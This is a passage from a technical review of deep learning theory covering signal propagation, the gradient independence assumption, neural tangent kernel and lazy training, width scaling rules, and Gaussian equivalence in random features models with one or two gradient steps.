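The most extreme case assigns each of $p$ inputs to a random one of $p$ outputs. The strength of a mode is then the square root of the number of inputs that share its output. Gusev and colleagues prove that, in the limit where $p$ and the width grow together, training accuracy first rises to 100%, then falls to 0, and then returns to 100% permanently if the hidden layer has more than about $0.63p$ units. The loss barely changes before accuracy reaches 0. If each input has its own output, all modes are equally strong, and accuracy doesn't collapse in a two-layer network.

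The early peak depends on the random start. In the aligned and balanced solution of Saxe and colleagues, the modes may not start in the proportions that produce the peak, so that solution accounts only for the collapse and the recovery. For $L\geq3$, Gusev and colleagues prove that the rise and the collapse occur from random weights, provided one mode is strictly the strongest. For more than three layers, their proof guarantees this only with probability at least one half. It is still unknown whether the same run always recovers.

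## Replacing weights with fresh random ones: signal propagation and gradient independence

The exact solutions for deep linear networks follow the weights throughout training, but only in networks without nonlinear activation functions. Mean-field theory keeps these functions and treats the weights as independent random numbers, as they are before training. Theorists can then calculate how signals and gradients behave in an untrained network of any given depth. For the gradients, they also assume that the backward pass uses fresh random weights, independent of those in the forward pass.

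### The size of signals and gradients

Take a fully connected network with $n$ units in every hidden layer. Draw each weight from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_w^2/n$, and each bias from one with variance $\sigma_b^2$. Unit $i$ in layer $l$ receives

$$z_i^l=\sum_j W_{ij}^l\,\phi(z_j^{l-1})+b_i^l,$$

where $\phi$ is the activation function. For given signals from below, this is a sum of independent Gaussian terms, so $z_i^l$ is itself Gaussian with mean 0. Its variance depends on the signals below only through the average of $\phi^2$ over the layer, and in a wide layer that average hardly varies from one random draw to another. The variance $q^l$ therefore follows a recursion,

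$$q^l=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\phi\big(\sqrt{q^{l-1}}\,z\big)^2\right]+\sigma_b^2,$$

with $z$ a standard normal variable. One number per layer has replaced $n^2$ weights. For the ReLU, only the positive half of the distribution contributes, so the expectation is $q^{l-1}/2$. Without biases, each layer multiplies the variance by $\sigma_w^2/2$.

Gradients travel the other way. Let $\delta_i^l$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to $z_i^l$. By the chain rule,

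$$\delta_i^l=\phi'(z_i^l)\sum_j W_{ji}^{l+1}\,\delta_j^{l+1}.$$

The same trick does not quite work here, because $\delta_j^{l+1}$ depends on the input to unit $j$, and the weight $W_{ji}^{l+1}$ helped to produce that input. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, got round this by assuming that the backward pass uses an independent copy of each weight matrix. Theorists call this the gradient independence assumption. With it, the expected square factorises:

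$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta^l)^2\big]=\chi\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta^{l+1})^2\big],\qquad \chi=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\phi'(\sqrt q\,z)^2\right].$$

The derivative of a ReLU is its gate. With random weights and no biases, each gate is open with probability one half, so $\chi=\sigma_w^2/2$ whatever the size of the signal. Small departures from $\sigma_w^2=2$ compound quickly over 50 layers:

| $\sigma_w^2$ | $\chi$ for the ReLU | Change in squared gradient over 50 layers |
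|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | $2^{-50}\approx9\times10^{-16}$ |
| 1.9 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.1 | 1.05 | 11 |
| 3 | 1.5 | $6\times10^{8}$ |

At $\sigma_w^2=1$ the length of the gradient is multiplied by about $3\times10^{-8}$, the square root of the figure in the table. Setting $\sigma_w^2=2$ gives He initialisation, a popular choice for ReLU networks, which its inventors derived in 2015 from the size of the hidden signals.

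### Testing the predicted depth

The factor $\chi$ also determines what happens to two similar inputs. Schoenholz and colleagues worked this out for bounded activation functions such as tanh, for which $q$ settles at a fixed value after a few layers. Their framework does not apply to the ReLU, for which $q$ may have no such value. If $\chi<1$, the signals from any two inputs converge until they are indistinguishable in the later layers, and gradients vanish. If $\chi>1$, the signals from similar inputs drift apart until the similarity is lost, and gradients explode.

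In both cases the difference between the two signals' correlation and its final value shrinks exponentially, by a factor of $e$ every $\xi$ layers. For $\chi<1$ this depth scale is $\xi=-1/\ln\chi$, which is 9.5 layers at $\chi=0.9$ and 99.5 at $\chi=0.99$, and it is infinite at $\chi=1$.

To test the backward recursion, Schoenholz and colleagues measured gradients on MNIST in random networks with 240 layers of 300 units, for $\sigma_w^2$ between 1 and 4. The squared gradient grew or shrank exponentially over many orders of magnitude, at close to the predicted rate. The main discrepancies were near $\chi=1$, and the researchers attributed them mostly to the limited width.

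They then trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with $\sigma_b^2=0.05$ and the same range of $\sigma_w^2$. Training worked when the depth was less than about $6\xi$, or 57 layers at $\chi=0.9$. This limit did not obviously depend on the dataset, the optimiser or the length of training, which ranged from 200 to 14,000 steps. Although $\xi$ comes from the theory, the factor of 6 comes from the experiments, and Schoenholz and colleagues had no explanation for it.

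Adding dropout makes it possible to test whether gradient size or information loss limits the trainable depth. A suitable $\sigma_w^2$ still keeps the gradients stable. But two copies of the same input pass through different random gates and become less alike, so $\xi$ is finite for every $\sigma_w^2$. Dropping 1% of the units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, and $\xi$ predicted the trainable region well. Stable gradients are therefore not enough for training, because the signals must also retain some information about how the inputs are related.

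### What an independent copy leaves out

The backward pass really uses the transposes of the forward matrices. Greg Yang (2020), in *Tensor Programs III*, gives a small calculation that shows what can go wrong. Let $A$ be an $n\times n$ matrix of independent Gaussian entries with variance $1/n$, and $v$ a vector of independent standard normal entries. Then

$$(A^\top Av)_i=v_i\sum_jA_{ji}^2+\sum_j\sum_{k\neq i}A_{ji}A_{jk}v_k .$$

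The first sum adds $n$ squares that average $1/n$, so it is close to 1 and the first term is close to $v_i$. The remaining terms behave like fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1. If an independent copy replaces $A^\top$, the squares become products of unrelated numbers, which average out to zero, and only the noise is left. The true result contains an extra copy of $v$, so its average squared entry is 2 instead of 1.

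The same thing can happen in a network. Suppose that a matrix $W$ carries activations $x$ forward to $h=Wx$, and that its transpose carries a gradient $u$ back. Knowing $h$ tells us something about $W$, but only in the direction of $x$. In every other direction $W$ is still random, so for large $n$

$$W^\top u\approx\frac{h\cdot u}{\|x\|^2}\,x+\widetilde W^\top u,$$

where $\widetilde W$ is an independent copy of $W$. The shortcut keeps only the second term. Since $\|x\|^2$ grows in proportion to $n$, the shortcut is accurate if $h\cdot u$ grows more slowly than that.

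Whether the extra term disappears in wide networks depends on the last layer. If the output is a weighted sum of the units $\phi(h_j)$ with random weights $v_j$, then $u_j$ is proportional to $v_j\phi'(h_j)$. The terms of $h\cdot u$ have random signs and largely cancel, so their sum grows only like $\sqrt n$ and the extra term disappears.

### When the shortcut is exact

Before anyone had proved this, the shortcut had a good record. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) cites excellent matches with experiments on fully connected, residual and convolutional networks. In the same year, Yang (2019), in *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing*, proved that it gives the correct infinite-width answers for most standard architectures, using a conditioning argument that a mathematician had first applied to spin glasses. Yang (2020), in *Tensor Programs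 II*, states the condition as a simple check on the output weights:

- They have mean zero.
- They are independent of all the other parameters.
- The network does not use them anywhere else.

Under this condition, averages over the units of a layer, such as the average squared gradient, converge to the values that independent copies of the weights would give. The activation function and its derivative must grow no faster than a polynomial, as is true for the ReLU. The theorem also allows a network to use the same matrix several times, as recurrent networks do. The random weights must be Gaussian, and the depth must stay fixed while the width grows, so the theorem does not cover limits where the depth also goes to infinity.

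The limit can be accurate at ordinary widths. Yang compared the predicted gradient sizes with simulations of a 1,000-unit LSTM, a type of recurrent network, over 20 steps of backpropagation. The theoretical curves completely overlapped the simulated averages.

The shortcut fails if the output is a plain average of the last layer's units. Yang's example uses $n$ inputs to the last hidden layer that all equal 1, the activation function $\phi(z)=z^2$ and $\sigma_w^2=1$. The gradient with respect to those inputs, multiplied by $n$, is $2W^\top Wx$. Its entries average 2 and their squares average 8, but the shortcut gives 0 and 4. A ReLU has the same problem, because $h\cdot u$ is then a sum of the nonnegative terms $\max(0,h_j)$.

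Batch normalisation is a common technique that rescales each unit's input to have mean 0 and variance 1 across a batch of training examples. Yang's 2019 theorem excludes it because its derivative is unbounded where all the examples give a unit the same input. In *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019) used the shortcut anyway, without proof, and found excellent agreement with simulations. *Tensor Programs II* lists batch normalisation among the architectures it covers, and its calculations for a batch-normalised ReLU network agree with simulations.

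The predictions were surprising because engineers use batch normalisation to make training easier. In a newly initialised ReLU network with large batches, it makes the squared gradient grow by a factor of $\pi/(\pi-1)\approx1.47$ per layer, or about 200 million over 50 layers. No choice of initial weight variance prevents this. Pennington and his co-authors could not train batch-normalised ReLU networks deeper than about 50 layers on MNIST without skip connections.

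Networks with 10 to 50 layers did train, although their gradients also exploded at the start. After a single step, the largest gradients produced the largest weights, and batch normalisation then scaled those gradients down. The calculation for random weights therefore predicted the gradients correctly at the first step but poorly at the second.

### The limit in which training changes almost nothing

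In *Tensor Programs III*, Yang adds that "we make no claim about trained weights". Each step of gradient descent changes a weight matrix by a product of the gradients above it and the activations below it. The weights then depend on the data. They also depend on one another, because each layer's gradient is computed using the weights of the layers above.

In one limit these dependencies have no effect on the outcome. Arthur Jacot and colleagues found it in 2018 by studying the neural tangent kernel,

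$$\Theta(x,x')=\nabla_Wf_W(x)\cdot\nabla_Wf_W(x').$$

As in linear networks, it measures how a training step on $x'$ affects the output on $x$. For the squared error and a single output, gradient flow changes the vector $f$ of outputs on the training examples according to

$$\dot f=-\Theta\,(f-y).$$

This equation is exact at any width, but $\Theta$ normally changes along with the weights. Jacot and colleagues proved that, under a suitable scaling of the weights, two things happen as the width goes to infinity. The kernel at the start of training becomes the same for every random draw, and it then stays constant for any fixed length of training. The solution is

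$$f(t)-y=e^{-\Theta t}\,(f(0)-y).$$

The error along each eigenvector of $\Theta$ decays at a rate set by its eigenvalue. With eigenvalues of 10 and 0.1, the error along the first eigenvector halves every 0.07 units of time, and the error along the second every 6.9. If no eigenvalue is zero, the network fits any targets exactly. The loss may still have spurious minima, but training never gets near them.

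The starting kernel comes from the two recursions above, extended to pairs of inputs. Each weight matrix contributes the similarity of the activations below it multiplied by the similarity of the gradients above it. Jacot and colleagues' proof does not need to assume gradient independence, because it lets the layers become infinitely wide one at a time. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* nevertheless describes gradient independence as an implicit assumption of the proof. Yang had written much the same in an early version of his 2019 paper, but withdrew it because the layers are widened one at a time. In real networks the layers have similar widths, and Yang's proof lets them grow together. *Tensor Programs IIb* (2021) addresses the training half of the result for general architectures.

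### Why the hidden features stay fixed

A network with one input, fixed at 1, and $n$ linear hidden units is enough to show the effect of width. Its output is

$$f=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n v_iw_i,$$

where all the weights start as standard normal variables. The kernel is the sum of all the squared weights divided by $n$, which is close to 2. Suppose that $f$ starts at 0 and the target is 1. With $n=10{,}000$, training changes $w_i$ by about $0.005\,v_i$, so a typical weight moves by half a percent of its size. Each unit contributes only about $0.0001$ to the change in the output, but all the contributions have the same sign and add up to 1. The kernel ends at 2.0001.

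The more units a network has, the less each one has to change during training. In the infinite-width limit, the hidden features on every input keep their random starting values, although the output changes as much as the targets require. This is called lazy training, and it differs from training only the last layer because all the weights move and contribute to the kernel.

Lazy training makes a deep network equivalent to a linear model with fixed features, but this also limits it. Simon and colleagues note that such models often need far more data than real networks because they can't adapt their features to the task. These linear models also avoid the non-convexity of the loss, which was the original reason for studying deep networks' landscapes.

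Other scalings keep the features moving at any width. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, divide the output by an extra factor $\gamma_0\sqrt n$ and multiply the learning rate by $\gamma_0^2n$ to compensate. A smaller output multiplier forces the weights to move further to reach the same target. In the example, the output now follows

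$$\dot f=2\sqrt{1+\gamma_0^2f^2}\;(y-f),$$

which has the same form as the earlier equation for a mode whose two layers start at different sizes. The square root, with its factor of 2, is the kernel.

| $\gamma_0$ | Typical change in a weight, relative to its initial size | Kernel, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (the lazy scaling at $n=10{,}000$) | 0.5% | 2 to 2.0001 |
| 1 | 47% | 2 to 2.8 |
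| 10 | 250% | 2 to 20 |

### Restoring the correlations

This example has no matrix between hidden layers, so assuming gradient independence leaves nothing out. With two or more hidden layers, training creates the problem that the condition on the last layer ruled out at the start. The first update adds to a layer's activations a component proportional to the gradient that the layer received through $W^\top$. On the next forward pass, this component goes back up through $W$, so the layer above receives $WW^\top$ applied to its own earlier gradient. As in the calculation with $A^\top A$, part of that gradient comes back unchanged.

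Bordelon and Pehlevan's theory keeps track of this returning part. In an infinitely wide network, the units of a layer behave like independent draws from one distribution, so it is enough to follow a single typical unit. Its input $h$ on training example $\mu$ at time $t$ is

$$h_\mu(t)=u_\mu(t)+\gamma_0\int_0^t\!ds\sum_\alpha\big[A_{\mu\alpha}(t,s)+\Delta_\alpha(s)\,\Phi_{\mu\alpha}(t,s)\big]\,g_\alpha(s).$$

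- $u$ is Gaussian noise from the initial random weights.
- $g_\alpha$ is the gradient that reached the unit on example $\alpha$, suitably scaled.
- $\Delta_\alpha$ is the error on example $\alpha$ (target minus output, for the squared error).
- $\Phi$ is the similarity between the activations of the layer below on two examples at two times.
- $A$ measures how strongly those activations respond to the gradients that came down through the same initial weights.

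The $\Delta\Phi$ term is the ordinary effect of the weight updates, and the $A$ term is the returning gradient. A matching equation with its own correction $B$ describes the backward signals. The distribution of $h$ depends on the similarities, and the similarities are averages over that distribution, so the equations must be solved together. Bordelon and Pehlevan do this by repeatedly sampling units and recalculating the averages. For deep linear networks, the equations reduce to matrix algebra and need no sampling.

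Assuming gradient independence amounts to setting $A=B=0$. The approximation still allows feature learning because it keeps the $\Delta\Phi$ term. The corrections $A$ and $B$ vanish at the start of training and in the lazy limit $\gamma_0\to0$, which explains why the approximation had done so well in earlier tests.

Bordelon and Pehlevan then tested the independence assumption outside those conditions, in a linear network with five hidden layers of 1,000 units, 100 training examples and $\gamma_0=1$. When $W$ and $W^\top$ were treated as independent, the predicted loss no longer followed the real one, and the predicted similarities between hidden features drifted away from those in the network. A constant kernel also failed, as did a calculation that added only the leading correction to it. The full theory remained accurate over a wide range of $\gamma_0$. Since the test network was linear,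 treating $W$ and $W^\top$ as unrelated is enough to cause these errors, even without a nonlinear activation function.

The full theory also worked for a tanh network with three hidden layers, trained on 10 images from CIFAR-10. It matched the distribution of the units' inputs before and after training, almost perfectly from a width of about 500. But the derivation uses methods from physics that are not fully rigorous, and it assumes that the number of examples and the training time stay fixed as the width grows. The calculation also takes time proportional to $P^3T^3$ for $P$ examples and $T$ time steps, and it is faster than training the network only if the width is much larger than $PT$. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 steps, the width would have to be far more than a million units per layer.

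### What width scaling kept

Engineers now use this programme mainly for its rules on how to scale a network's weights and outputs with its width. Initial weights still shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the width, which keeps the hidden signals from exploding or vanishing. Simon and colleagues explain that multiplying the last layer's output by one over the width, instead of one over its square root, lets the network learn features even in the infinite-width limit. In 2021, Greg Yang and Edward Hu extended this to networks of any depth with a set of scaling rules called the Maximal Update Parameterization, or μP. At $\gamma_0=1$, Bordelon and Pehlevan's equations describe the same infinite-width training process.

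Networks of different widths then train alike, so engineers can tune settings such as the learning rate on a small model and use them on a large one. When Bordelon and Pehlevan trained convolutional networks to tell two CIFAR classes apart, networks with 250 and 500 channels had almost the same loss curves at a fixed $\gamma_0$. A larger $\gamma_0$ made both train faster.

These rules don't include gradient independence or fixed features, though lazy training may still describe some of what engineers do. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that during fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, a language model changes almost linearly with its weights.

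The right scaling for depth is less clear. In residual networks, where each layer adds its output to a running total, theorists can divide each layer's contribution by the depth or by the square root of the depth. Both choices have a stable infinite-depth limit, but they lead to different solutions in realistic architectures. Simon and colleagues write that it is not yet clear which limit matters more.

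## Replacing a nonlinear unit with a linear one plus noise: random features

The random features model goes a step further than lazy training and freezes the hidden weights at their random starting values. It has one hidden layer, and only its output weights train. With $d$ inputs and $p$ hidden units, the output is

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{p}a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x),$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function. The entries of each weight vector $w_i$ are independent Gaussians with variance $1/d$, so its length is close to 1. The output is linear in the weights $a_i$, so fitting them with the squared error is ordinary linear regression and has no spurious minima. The hard part is calculating the training error and the error on new inputs, because $\sigma$ makes the hidden units depend on each other in complicated ways. Theorists therefore replace each hidden unit with a linear unit plus independent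 noise, and they have proved conditions under which this doesn't change the errors.

### Splitting the activation function

Suppose the inputs are independent standard Gaussians. Each hidden unit then receives a number $z$ that is very nearly standard Gaussian too, and we can split its output into a constant, a linear part and a remainder:

$$\sigma(z)=\mu_0+\mu_1z+r(z),\qquad \mu_0=\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)],\qquad \mu_1=\mathbb{E}[z\,\sigma(z)].$$

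The first two terms are the best straight-line fit to $\sigma$ under the Gaussian distribution. The remainder $r$ has mean zero and is uncorrelated with $z$. Its standard deviation is

$$\mu_2=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]-\mu_0^2-\mu_1^2}.$$

For the ReLU, only positive $z$ contributes to the expectations, so $\mu_0=1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.399$, $\mu_1=\tfrac12$ and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]=\tfrac12$, which gives $\mu_2\approx0.301$. Since $\sigma(z)=\tfrac12 z+\tfrac12|z|$, subtracting the constant and linear terms leaves a remainder of $\tfrac12|z|-0.399$.

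The replacement keeps the straight line and swaps the remainder for noise of the same size. Unit $i$ now outputs

$$\mu_0+\mu_1\,w_i\cdot x+\mu_2\,\varepsilon_i,$$

with a fresh standard normal $\varepsilon_i$ for every unit and every example. The table compares two activation functions with the spin-glass model's coin-flip gate at $\rho=\tfrac12$.

| Unit | Constant | Linear coefficient | Size of remainder | Linear share of variance |
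|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.399 | 0.5 | 0.301 | 73% |
| tanh | 0 | 0.606 | 0.166 | 93% |
| Coin-flip gate | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

The coin-flip gate has the same linear coefficient as the ReLU, but it has no constant term, and its noise is larger than the ReLU's nonlinear remainder.

### The equivalence theorem

Several groups had noticed that the replacement gave accurate predictions, and they used it as a conjecture. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, proved it for the case where the number of examples $n$, the number of inputs $d$ and the number of hidden units $p$ all grow in fixed proportion. In the limit, a model trained on the linear-plus-noise units has the same training error and the same test error as one trained on the real units. Theorists call this Gaussian equivalence. The theorem assumes that:

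- the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, and the target depends on a single direction of the input;
- the hidden weights are independent Gaussians and also independent of the data;
- the loss is convex and smooth, like the squared error or the logistic loss, and training includes a strongly convex penalty on the output weights;
- the activation function is odd, meaning $\sigma(-z)=-\sigma(z)$, and has three bounded derivatives.

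The result for the test error also assumes that the Gaussian model's training error has a well-behaved limit. The tanh function meets the conditions on the activation function, but the ReLU does not, because it is neither odd nor smooth. Hu and Lu still expect the equivalence to hold for the ReLU.

Modeling the remainders as independent noise is plausible because the remainders of different units are almost uncorrelated. Two random weight vectors in $d$ dimensions have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt d$, so with $d=10{,}000$ the inputs to two units have a correlation of about 0.01. The units' linear parts have the same correlation, but their ReLU remainders have a correlation of only about 0.0001, the square of that value.

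Even tiny correlations can matter when there are many units. Across $p$ units, they can shift an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix by roughly $\sqrt p$ times their typical size. With $p=10{,}000$, this is about 1 for the linear parts, which is too much to ignore, but about 0.01 for the remainders. (The squared cosines also have a positive average, whose effect is similar to changing the constant $\mu_0$.)

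The real units and their replacements thus have nearly the same means and covariances. The network's output is a weighted sum of many units, so a central limit theorem suggests that only these means and covariances should matter.

The output weights are trained on the same examples, but a central limit theorem needs weights that are independent of the data. Hu and Lu therefore swap one example at a time. They start with real features for all $n$ examples, replace one example's features with linear-plus-noise features, retrain, and repeat until they have replaced them all. To measure the effect of one swap, they compare both versions with a model trained without that example. That model's weights are independent of the example, so the central limit theorem applies to its prediction for that example, provided no single output weight is too large. Each swap changes the average training error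 by at most about $p^{-3/2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With $p = 10{,}000$ units and as many examples, each swap changes the error by at most about 0.000001, so all 10,000 swaps change it by at most about 0.01.

The independence assumption is necessary. When Hu and Lu plotted a trained model's outputs on its own training examples, the distribution was visibly non-Gaussian, and it became more so as they weakened the penalty.

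### Simulations and extensions

Hu and Lu also compared the two models at a moderate size, with 200 inputs and 600 examples, varying the number of hidden units and averaging over 100 trials. One experiment used ReLU units and the squared error, and the other used tanh units and the logistic loss to sort inputs into two classes. In both, the real and replacement models had very similar training and test errors, and these errors matched the analytical predictions for the Gaussian model. The ReLU result is useful evidence outside the theorem's conditions, but that experiment used a linear target, so it didn't test what happens to a nonlinear one.

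*Universality of max-margin classifiers* (Montanari, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) extends the equivalence to classifiers that maximise the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training example. This case is harder because the result depends on the worst-placed examples instead of an average over all of them, so a few unusual examples might decide it. The paper proves that the number of examples determining the boundary grows in proportion to $n$, which spreads the influence widely enough for the equivalence to hold. The proof still requires a smooth activation function with mean zero, so it again does not cover the ReLU, although the equivalence is expected to hold there too.

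Independent noise is therefore much better justified here than random gates were in the spin-glass model, where no theorem shows that the replacement preserves the loss. But the proof requires many inputs, and hidden weights that are random, fixed and unrelated to the target. With a single input $x$, the ReLU remainder of every unit is a multiple of $|x|$ plus a constant, so the remainders are perfectly correlated and can't be treated as independent noise.

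### Only the linear part of the target is learned

If the units behave like linear units plus noise, the network can't do better than a linear model. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, state this as a lower bound on the test error. They split the target in the same way as the activation function,

$$f^*(x)=\mu_0^*+\mu_1^*\,\beta\cdot x+f^*_{\text{nonlinear}}(x),$$

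where $\beta$ is a vector of length 1 and the last term is uncorrelated with every linear function of the input. When $n$, $d$ and $p$ grow in proportion, the mean squared error on new inputs is at least the variance of the last term, whatever the strength of the penalty. The same bound applies to regression with the network's initial neural tangent kernel, which describes lazy training.

For the target $\max(0,\beta\cdot x)$, the bound is $\mu_2^2\approx0.091$, or 27% of the target's variance. A single trained ReLU unit could represent this target exactly. For $\tanh(\beta\cdot x)$, the bound is only 7% of the variance, so a linear fit is good. The target $(\beta\cdot x)^2$ has no linear part, so the model does no better than always predicting the average.

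The nonlinear part of the target also makes the linear part harder to learn, because it acts like random errors in the training labels. Adding units in proportion to the number of inputs doesn't help. Ba and colleagues cite proofs that, for input vectors on a sphere, learning more than the linear part takes on the order of $d^2$ examples, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, that is about a million examples.

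### Where the equivalence fails

A random features model can learn quadratic functions when it has $d^2$ examples and $d^2$ hidden units. At this size, the correlations between the remainders are no longer negligible. With $d=10{,}000$, as in the earlier estimate, the number of units rises to $10^8$, so correlations of 0.0001 can shift an eigenvalue by about 1.

The natural repair is to split off a quadratic part of the activation function as well and treat only what is left as noise. The Gaussian model then has one independent Gaussian variable for each of the $d(d+1)/2$ squares and pairwise products of the input coordinates. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this model can give wrong answers when the target depends on only a few directions of the input and either the training loss or the test loss is not quadratic.

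In a regression on all quadratic functions, let the target be $(G^2-1)/\sqrt2$, where $G=\beta\cdot x$ is a standard Gaussian. The fitted model's output contains a multiple of this function plus approximately Gaussian noise. The Gaussian model replaces the function with a standard normal variable. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, but $(G^2-1)/\sqrt2$ is positive for only 32% of inputs, while a standard normal variable is positive for 50%. Squared errors depend only on means and covariances, so the replacement doesn't change them, but it does change the share of misclassified inputs.

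A target that spreads its weight over all the quadratic functions does not cause this problem, because a sum of many small terms is close to Gaussian. Wen and colleagues compared the two kinds of target in simulations with ReLU units, 50 inputs and 1,250 examples. One target was a cubic polynomial of a single direction, and the other spread the same amount of each degree randomly over all the polynomials of that degree. The Gaussian model makes the same predictions for both. These predictions were correct for the spread-out target with every combination of training and test losses they tried, but for the single-direction target only when both losses were squared error.

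Their corrected version, the Conditional Gaussian Equivalent model, keeps the important directions as they are and replaces everything else with Gaussian variables. For a target that depends on one direction, each hidden unit becomes

$$\mu_0+\mu_1\,(w_i\cdot\beta)\,G+\mu_2'\,(w_i\cdot\beta)^2\,\frac{G^2-1}{\sqrt2}+\text{Gaussian terms independent of }G,$$

where $\mu_2'$ is the activation function's quadratic coefficient. If the target depends on $s$ directions, the model keeps those $s$ directions and their $s(s+1)/2$ squares and products. This is few enough that the model remains solvable.

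Wen and colleagues prove that the corrected model gives the right training and test errors in the limit. Their proof again requires stricter conditions than those in their simulations. The activation function must be a polynomial, for example, and its linear coefficient must shrink slowly as $d$ grows, which they describe as a technical assumption. The result for test errors needs further conditions on the losses.

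In a classification task with 50 inputs and 1,125 examples, the model can fit every training label only when the number of hidden units exceeds a sharp threshold. The corrected model predicts this threshold closely, but the ordinary Gaussian model puts it in the wrong place.

### One gradient step on the hidden weights

Besides using more data, one can get past the linear limit by training the hidden weights. Ba and colleagues study a single gradient step on these weights. They hold the output weights at small random values during the step, then fit them by regression on fresh examples. As before, $n$, $d$ and $p$ grow in proportion.

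The network's output is close to zero at the start, so for the squared error with learning rate $\eta$ the step adds

$$\eta\,a_i\,\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}y_k\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x_k)\,x_k$$

to the weights of unit $i$. The average of $\sigma'$ is $\mu_1$. Putting this average into the sum gives

$$w_i\;\to\;w_i+\eta\,\mu_1a_i\,\hat\beta,\qquad \hat\beta=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}y_kx_k .$$

For a ReLU, this replaces each gate with its probability of being open, as averaging over coin flips does. Here the error is provably small, at least for smooth activation functions and random starting weights. All the units move along the same direction $\hat\beta$, forwards or backwards depending on the sign of $a_i$, so the change to the weight matrix has approximately rank 1, like the change in features after the first step in a deep linear network.

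The vector $\hat\beta$ is a simple linear estimate of the target, and its average is $\mu_1^*\beta$, so the direction the units learn comes entirely from the target's linear part. If the target has no linear part, $\hat\beta$ contains only noise.

How much this helps depends on the learning rate. With $p=10{,}000$, a typical output weight starts at about 0.01. If $\mu_1=0.5$ and $\hat\beta$ has length 1, a learning rate of 1 moves each hidden weight vector by about half a percent of its length, while a learning rate of $\sqrt p=100$ moves it by about half its length.

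If the learning rate stays constant as the network grows, Gaussian equivalence still holds after any fixed number of steps. Ba and colleagues prove this for odd activation functions, with fresh data for the final regression. If the activation function and the target both have a linear part, a single step lowers the test error below that of the random features model for any ratios between $n$, $d$ and $p$. But the error can't fall below the linear bound. In simulations with 512 inputs, the theory matched the test error over 50 small steps, although in another experiment the equivalence appeared to fail when training continued for longer.

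If the learning rate grows like $\sqrt p$, the network can beat the linear bound for certain targets. Each unit's input then contains a sizeable multiple of $\hat\beta\cdot x$ as well as its random part, and the multiple varies from unit to unit. The units therefore respond to $\hat\beta\cdot x$ in different nonlinear ways, and the output layer can combine these responses into a nonlinear function of $\hat\beta\cdot x$. The remainders all depend on $\hat\beta\cdot x$, so treating them as independent noise is no longer accurate.

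Between these two cases, the equivalence breaks down in stages. Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, show that a growing learning rate adds one polynomial of $\hat\beta\cdot x$ after another to the features. If $\eta$ grows like $p^\alpha$, the polynomial of degree $k$ appears once

$$\alpha>\frac{k-1}{2k}.$$

A rough calculation gives the same threshold. The degree-$k$ term has size $(\eta/\sqrt p)^k$ in each entry of the feature matrix, and because it has rank 1, its largest singular value is about $p$ times that. The random part of the matrix has singular values of about $\sqrt p$. The quadratic term's largest singular value therefore exceeds those of the random part when $\alpha>\tfrac14$, and the cubic term's does when $\alpha>\tfrac13$. With 10,000 units, these thresholds correspond to learning rates of about 10 and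 22, up to constant factors.

Theorists can still calculate the test error after such a step. *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (2024) does this by modelling the trained network as a "spiked" random features model, in which the hidden weights are random apart from the learned direction. *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (2026) describes how the network's kernel shifts towards functions aligned with the target. The size of the shift depends on the step size.

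### What a second step adds

One step can find only one direction, and only if the target has a linear part. Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, analyse a second step and find that it can remove both restrictions. If the learning rates of the two steps grow like $p^{\alpha_1}$ and $p^{\alpha_2}$, with both exponents below $\tfrac12$, the second step can add up to

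$$\left\lfloor\frac{\alpha_2}{1/2-\alpha_1}\right\rfloor$$

new directions to the weights. With $\alpha_1=0.3$ and $\alpha_2=0.4$, that is two. If $\alpha_1+\alpha_2<\tfrac12$, there are none, and two steps on the same data have the same effect as one step with the learning rates added together.

The new directions have the form

$$\frac1n\sum_k y_k\,\hat y_k^{\,q}\,x_k,\qquad \hat y_k=\hat\beta\cdot x_k,$$

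for $q=1,2,\dots$, where $\hat y_k$ is the prediction of the linear estimate from the first step. Whether they tell the network anything new about the target depends on whether the second step uses the same examples as the first.

Suppose the target is $y=z^3-3z$ with $z=\beta\cdot x$, which is uncorrelated with $z$. If the second step uses fresh examples, $\hat y_k$ is noise independent of the target, so the new directions contain no information about $\beta$. If it reuses the old examples, each target $y_k$ has already contributed to $\hat\beta$, so $\hat y_k$ contains about $(d/n)\,y_k$. For $q=2$, the sum then includes a term proportional to $y_k^3x_k$. The second step can therefore find $\beta$, because $y^3$ is correlated with $z$, with $\mathbb{E}[z\,y^3]=324$.

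Moniri and Hassani tested this target with 14,000 inputs, 40,000 examples and 20,000 tanh units, using the exponents 0.3 and 0.4. After one step, the weight matrix had one singular value outside the random bulk. After two steps on the same data it had two, as predicted, because the $q=1$ direction drops out for an odd activation function. The second singular vector aligned with $\beta$ when both steps used the same examples, but not when the second step used fresh ones.

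## Checking the idealised models against trained networks

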